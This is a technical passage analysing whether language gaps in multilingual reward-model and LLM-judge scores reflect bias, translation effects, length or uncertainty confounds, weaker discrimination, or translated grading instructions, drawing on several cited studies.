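The disagreement penalty is suitable for choosing between responses but distorts measurements of language differences. Applied to the Reasoning z-scores with β = 1, the formula gives −1.50 for English, −1.32 for Indonesian and −0.29 for Hindi. English falls below Indonesian even though both Skywork models score Indonesian low and one scores English higher than any other language. Disagreement would still lower the English result if both English scores had the opposite sign. The formula also applies no penalty when all the evaluators overrate a response equally, because their scores agree.

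## Whether a language gap that survives normalisation is a bias

All four reward models in the Cambridge study of 23 languages score Greek responses above the English originals, and z-normalisation keeps that gap. The gap is a bias if the two versions deserve the same score and the evaluator scores Greek more leniently. But translation may have changed the responses, or the evaluator may be worse at telling good responses from bad ones in Greek. For judges, the Greek grading instructions may also affect the scores.

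Suppose a response scores q in English, and the same evaluator gives its translation the score

$$s = c + a\,(q + t - c) + b$$

Here t is the change in quality that comes from translation. The factor a measures how far apart the evaluator places good and bad responses in that language. It is 1 if they are as far apart as in English, and a smaller value pulls all scores towards a midpoint c. The constant b is extra leniency, including any effect of translated instructions. Averaging over all responses and subtracting the English mean gives

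$$\bar s - \bar q = b + a\,\bar t + (1-a)(c-\bar q)$$

Z-normalisation divides this sum by a standard deviation, which does not separate the sum's three parts. A gap of 0.4 points could come from 0.4 points of leniency, from translations that are 0.4 points better, or from a = 0.6 if the English responses average one point below c.

### Leniency towards unfamiliar text

Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators are more lenient when they are less certain what good text looks like in a language. They measure this uncertainty with the summed negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a response. A language model reads the response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives each token a probability based on the instruction x and the tokens before it:

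$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{j}\log P(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1},x)$$

Less predictable text has a higher negative log-likelihood (NLL). For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 add 0.7, 2.3 and 3.9 to the NLL, for a total of 6.9. The researchers took the probabilities from the base language model behind each reward model.

Languages with a higher summed NLL tend to have higher scores. The Spearman correlation across the 23 languages was 0.81 after averaging over all four reward models and all four splits. Chinese fits this pattern even though it does not use the Latin script. Its NLL is among the lowest for three of the four models, and its scores are also low.

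The correlation is weaker for single models, ranging from 0.35 for URM to 0.67 for BTRM. It averages 0.38 over the 16 combinations of model and split. It is significantly positive in nine and significantly negative in one, the larger Skywork model on Reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues add up the NLL instead of averaging it per token. They argue that an average would hide the effect, because models split unfamiliar languages into more tokens. Their figures for URM show that this choice matters a great deal. The table lists those figures, along with the number of tokens that the two NLL figures imply and URM's mean score over the four splits.

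| Language | Summed NLL | NLL per token | Implied tokens | URM, mean z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | 278 | 0.93 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | 210 | 0.25 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.45 | 150 | −0.32 |
| Arabic | 4,853 | 31.55 | 154 | 0.26 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | 107 | −0.30 |

Hebrew has 2.6 times the summed NLL of English and 2.6 times as many tokens. In these data, summed NLL is therefore almost equivalent to length in tokens, and a reward model that gives longer inputs higher scores could produce the same correlation. Evaluators often score longer responses higher. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the ratings of a judge fine-tuned in the usual way correlated at 0.55 with response length, though longer responses may also have been better.

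Even summed NLL doesn't predict URM's scores well. Italian and Arabic have almost the same NLL, but their scores differ by 0.58. Hindi's NLL is much higher than Arabic's, but their scores are nearly equal.

The values per token are also implausibly high. A model that gave each of Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 possible tokens the same probability would have an NLL of 11.8 per token, and a working language model should have a much lower one. Values above 31 suggest an error in the calculation or a different unit.

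Zhou and colleagues also tried three measures that don't use token probabilities, and all three rise with the score across languages. Two come from URM, which predicts five attributes of a response and combines them into one reward. The spread among the five attributes has a correlation of 0.73 with the score, and the model's estimate of its own variance has a correlation of 0.43. For the third measure, they sampled five judgements of each response from Qwen 2.5 and five from Llama 3.1, grouped each model's judgements by meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all five agree. Its correlation with the score was 0.68 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.65 for Llama 3.1.

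These results make it less likely that token counts explain everything, but the measures have their own weaknesses. Across individual responses, the spread among URM's five attributes correlates with the score at 0.92. The two may be almost the same quantity, since a response with low values on all five attributes has both a low score and a small spread. The entropy measure relies on another model to decide which judgements mean the same thing, and that model may make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

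### Whether uncertainty explains the language effect

To test whether uncertainty accounts for the differences between languages, Zhou and colleagues fitted three regressions to each reward model's 9,200 scores, separately for each split. (The paper gives 36,800 scores per model, but that is the total for all four.) The first regression predicts a response's score from its NLL, the second from its language, and the third from both:

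$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{NLL} + \gamma_\ell + \varepsilon$$

Here γ is a separate constant for each language. If uncertainty explained the whole effect, adding language to a regression that already includes NLL would explain almost no additional variance. The table gives the share of variance that each regression explains.

| Model and split | NLL only | Language only | Both | Added by language after NLL |
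|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM, Chat-Hard | 16.1% | 4.0% | 18.0% | 1.9% |
| URM, Chat-Hard | 9.7% | 3.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| URM, Safety | 11.5% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 1.0% |
| Skywork 8B, Chat-Hard | 1.4% | 16.5% | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| Average of all 16 combinations | 6.2% | 4.4% | 10.8% | 4.6% |

Adding language significantly improved the prediction in 15 of the 16 combinations, all except URM on Safety. The researchers conclude that uncertainty is only part of the explanation. Their figures support the stronger conclusion that NLL accounts for little, if any, of the language effect on average, since language explains about as much variance after controlling for NLL (4.6%) as before (4.4%). In seven of the 16 combinations, language explains more variance after the control than before.

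This can happen because the third regression has a separate constant for each language, so it estimates the effect of NLL only from differences between responses in the same language. If high-NLL responses score lower within each language, the regression predicts lower scores for high-NLL languages too. When those languages score higher instead, the language constants have to differ by more than the languages' average scores do.

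Zhou and colleagues show this directly in their third analysis, where they regressed score on NLL separately within each language. The table gives the number of languages, out of 23, with a significantly positive slope and the number with a significantly negative one.

| Model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM | 3 positive | 23 positive | 23 positive | 2 positive, 1 negative |
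| URM | 16 negative | 23 negative | 8 positive | 23 positive |
| Skywork 27B | 1 positive | 3 negative | 23 positive | 2 positive |
| Skywork 8B | 7 negative | 16 negative | 19 positive | 16 positive |

Within every language on Chat-Hard, BTRM gives high-NLL responses higher scores, while URM gives them lower scores. Yet across languages, both models tend to score high-NLL languages higher on that split. A general rule that uncertainty raises scores therefore can't explain URM's results.

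Length may explain much of the conflict. Within one language, a response's summed NLL depends heavily on its length, so the slopes may mostly show whether a model favours long responses to a certain kind of prompt. The researchers could control for this because their data is parallel. Their description of a score includes a term for the response's content, but none of the regressions estimates it. With a separate constant for each response, the regression would compare a response only with its own translations, so a long response would no longer count as an uncertain one.

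### Original English and translated text

Only the English responses in the study are untranslated. The other versions come from Google Translate, with human checks. Gureja and colleagues removed prompts that depend on English spelling, vocabulary or grammar, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". They also removed some coding tasks that are hard to translate.

Translation quality affects how well evaluators order responses. Gureja and colleagues tested ten evaluators on a second version of the benchmark, translated with NLLB, a weaker translation model. Accuracy was 1 to 3% higher with Google's translations. For GPT-4 Turbo, it was 83.5% with Google and 81.2% with NLLB. They did not report whether average scores also changed, which we would need to know to compare language offsets.

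A preference for translated text could explain why the reward models score English lowest. Translation errors can't easily explain it, because they would normally make responses worse. Zhang and colleagues tested judges for such a preference in 30 languages, with 200 pairs of texts in each. Each pair contained a text written by a person and a back-translation of it, which a machine had made by translating the text into another language and back again. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only the verdicts that stayed the same.

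GPT-4o rarely chose the machine-made version in high-resource languages but did so more often in languages with fewer resources. The preference was usually too weak to make judges choose translated text more than half the time. In another of the team's tests, the judge fine-tuned in the usual way chose translated text in 24.7% of consistent verdicts, and the team's own training method reduced this to 8.3%.

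Judges were more likely to choose the machine-made version when it was more predictable than the human one. This seems to contradict the idea that unpredictable text gets higher scores, but the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues compared texts in the same language and averaged the negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token, with an English translation as context. Zhou and colleagues compared languages and summed the NLL. The same evaluator could show both patterns if it favours predictable wording within a language but is more lenient in unfamiliar languages.

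A preference for translated text could explain why English scores below the other 22 languages, but it could explain the differences among those 22 only if it varied between them. In the reward models' published averages, Greek is 1.08 above English and 0.92 above Chinese and Indonesian, the next-lowest languages. About 85% of the range is therefore between languages whose text Google Translate produced from the same English source. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the preference does vary with a language's resources, but their largest effects were in low-resource languages, which the Cambridge study does not include.

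Researchers could test whether translation contributes to the gap by translating the English responses into German and back, then scoring both English versions. If the back-translated version scores higher, at least part of the gap comes from translation. An offset estimated from translated Greek might then be the wrong correction for text that Greek speakers wrote themselves.

### Leniency or weaker discrimination

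Zhou and colleagues compared languages using only the rejected response from each pair. An evaluator that is worse at telling good responses from bad ones in some language would score bad responses higher and good ones lower, which would look like leniency when only the bad responses are compared. They did not test whether this explains the gap.

In an invented example, an evaluator gives rejected English responses an average score of 2.0 and preferred ones an average of 4.5. In a second language, it adds 0.4 points to every score. In a third, it grades 60% of the responses correctly but misinterprets the rest and gives them an average of 3.

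| Responses | English | Language with leniency | Language with weaker discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Preferred | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Difference | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The rejected responses average 2.4 in both languages, so z-normalising their scores with the same mean and standard deviation puts both languages the same distance from English. The two cases differ in the preferred responses, whose average rises by 0.4 under leniency and falls by 0.6 under weaker discrimination.

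The two cases also need different corrections. Subtracting 0.4 points restores the English averages in the first language. In the second, the same subtraction corrects the average for rejected responses but lowers the average for preferred responses to 3.5, one point below their English average. A threshold of 4 would then exclude most of the preferred responses in that language.

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, found the same pattern of weaker discrimination on other data. They used 50 human-translated reading-comprehension exercises in each of 122 languages. Each good response was a complete exercise, and each bad one combined the passage, question and answer choices from different exercises, so that it made no sense. In languages with fewer resources, the good responses scored lower and the bad ones higher. This happened with GPT-4, the open judge Prometheus 2, and the smaller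 Skywork reward model from the Cambridge study.

Some of Prometheus 2's comments suggest a cause. It gave one good exercise a score of 5 in English, with a comment that the question was clear, but gave the Malayalam version a 1, with a comment that the question was disconnected from the passage. It gave a scrambled exercise a 1 in English and a 5 in Amharic. Mistakes in both directions bring the average scores for good and bad responses closer together.

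Son and colleagues summarise this with the Language Consistency Index. For N languages, with ΔS as the difference between the average scores of good and bad responses,

$$\text{LCI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta S_\ell}{\max_k \Delta S_k}$$

Judges from commercial providers scored around 0.8 or higher, and the open evaluators rarely exceeded 0.6. In the invented example, English and the language with weaker discrimination give an index of (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. A constant offset cancels in each difference, so English and the language scored leniently give 1, the value Son and colleagues associate with a perfectly fair evaluator. The index detects weaker discrimination but not leniency, whereas both affect averages of rejected responses alone.

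The Cambridge data contain indirect signs of weaker discrimination. On Chat, URM orders 97% of English pairs correctly but only 56% of Hebrew ones, and its average score for rejected responses is second highest in Hebrew among the 23 languages. In the reward models' published averages, languages with lower pairwise accuracy also tend to have higher mean scores for rejected responses. The correlation is −0.78 on Safety and −0.42 on Chat, where Hebrew accounts for part of it.

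A constant offset alone would not create this correlation. But evaluators may be both more lenient and less accurate in languages with fewer resources, so the correlation doesn't prove that weaker discrimination causes the gap.

The narrower spread of scores in some languages is also consistent with weaker discrimination. The standard deviation in Hindi is 79% of that in English. As a rough guide, suppose preferred responses score two standard deviations above rejected ones, and weaker discrimination moves both towards their midpoint. Shrinking their distances from it to 79% would raise the rejected responses' scores by 0.21 standard deviations, about half of the reward models' gap between Hindi and English, which is close to 0.4 standard deviations.

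Comparing the preferred responses across languages would be a much better test. Zhou and colleagues must already have those scores for Chat and Safety, because they needed them to calculate pairwise accuracy.

### Translated grading instructions

A Cambridge judge's language offset also includes the effect of translating its instructions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* measured this effect separately. Four judges graded the same material twice, once with English instructions and once with the instructions, criteria and grade definitions translated into the material's language. The table shows how much the average grade changed after translation, on a scale from 1 to 5.

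| Language | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| French | 0.20 | 1.24 | −0.68 | −0.74 |
| Persian | −1.19 | 1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | 0.76 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Average of 19 languages | −0.32 | 0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Many of these changes are larger than the half-point gap between the highest and lowest languages in the Cambridge judges' combined grades. They also differ in direction between judges. Gemma's increases are large partly because it gave unusually low grades with the plain English prompt.

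Two of these judges, Aya Expanse and the larger Qwen model, were also used in the Cambridge study, where both graded Persian higher than French. Translated instructions are unlikely to explain the gap. They lowered Aya Expanse's Persian grades by 1.19 points and raised its French grades by 0.20, which would make Persian look worse. For Qwen, they affected the two languages almost equally, so they would barely change the gap.

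The comparison is only rough, though, because the judges in the prompting study mostly graded reference answers written by people. Those grades were often close to 5 and had more room to fall than the grades of rejected responses. Also, native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so poor wording may have caused some of the changes.

Translating the instructions can also change how well a judge grades. On translations involving African languages, Aya Expanse's correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 with English instructions to 0.22 with translated ones, while Gemma's rose from 0.41 to 0.46. An offset correction can't undo this, because the judge now ranks the responses differently.

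The reward models received no instructions and still scored languages differently, so translated instructions can't be the only cause of the gap. Researchers could find out how much translated instructions contribute to the gap for judges by giving the judges the same English instructions for all 23 languages and comparing the results.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* includes a checklist item on whether researchers validated their judge in every language they used it for. Because the language of the instructions can change both the level and the accuracy of the grades, such validation applies only to the instruction language tested.

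### Changing only the language of the response

In the Cambridge study, the prompt and the response change language together. An earlier benchmark of cultural awareness kept the prompt fixed and translated only the response. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers ten cultures, each with its own language. For this test, the researchers sampled 100 questions of cultural common knowledge in each language and scored the responses in all ten languages. They measured consistency as

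$$e^{-k|\Delta|}$$

where Δ is the difference between the score of a translated response and the score of the same response in the language of the prompt. The constant k sets how quickly consistency falls as the difference grows, and a value of 1 means that the two scores are equal.

Consistency varied widely between reward models and between prompt languages. Models that did better on the benchmark overall were generally more consistent, but none was equally consistent for all prompt languages. The best model was fairly consistent with Chinese prompts, and the next two favoured English.

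The researchers also compared the effects of changing a response's language and changing its content. Using 300 examples from Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, they replaced the central cultural concept in a response, translated the response, reworded it, or removed explicit mentions of the culture. The best models' scores changed most when the central concept changed. The weaker models' scores changed more with the other edits, even though these preserved the substance.

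This is more direct evidence of bias than a gap between averages, because it compares the effect of language with the effect of a real change in content. But a lower score for a translated response can be justified, because someone who asks a question in Arabic may have good reason to prefer an answer in Arabic to the same answer in Chinese. The Cambridge design avoids this problem, since each response is in the language of its prompt.

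The consistency measure also depends on each reward model's scale. If k is 0.1, a difference of 2 points gives a consistency of 0.82. A second model with the same preferences but scores spread five times as widely would have a difference of 10 points and a consistency of 0.37. To compare models fairly, researchers would first have to divide each difference by the standard deviation of that model's scores.
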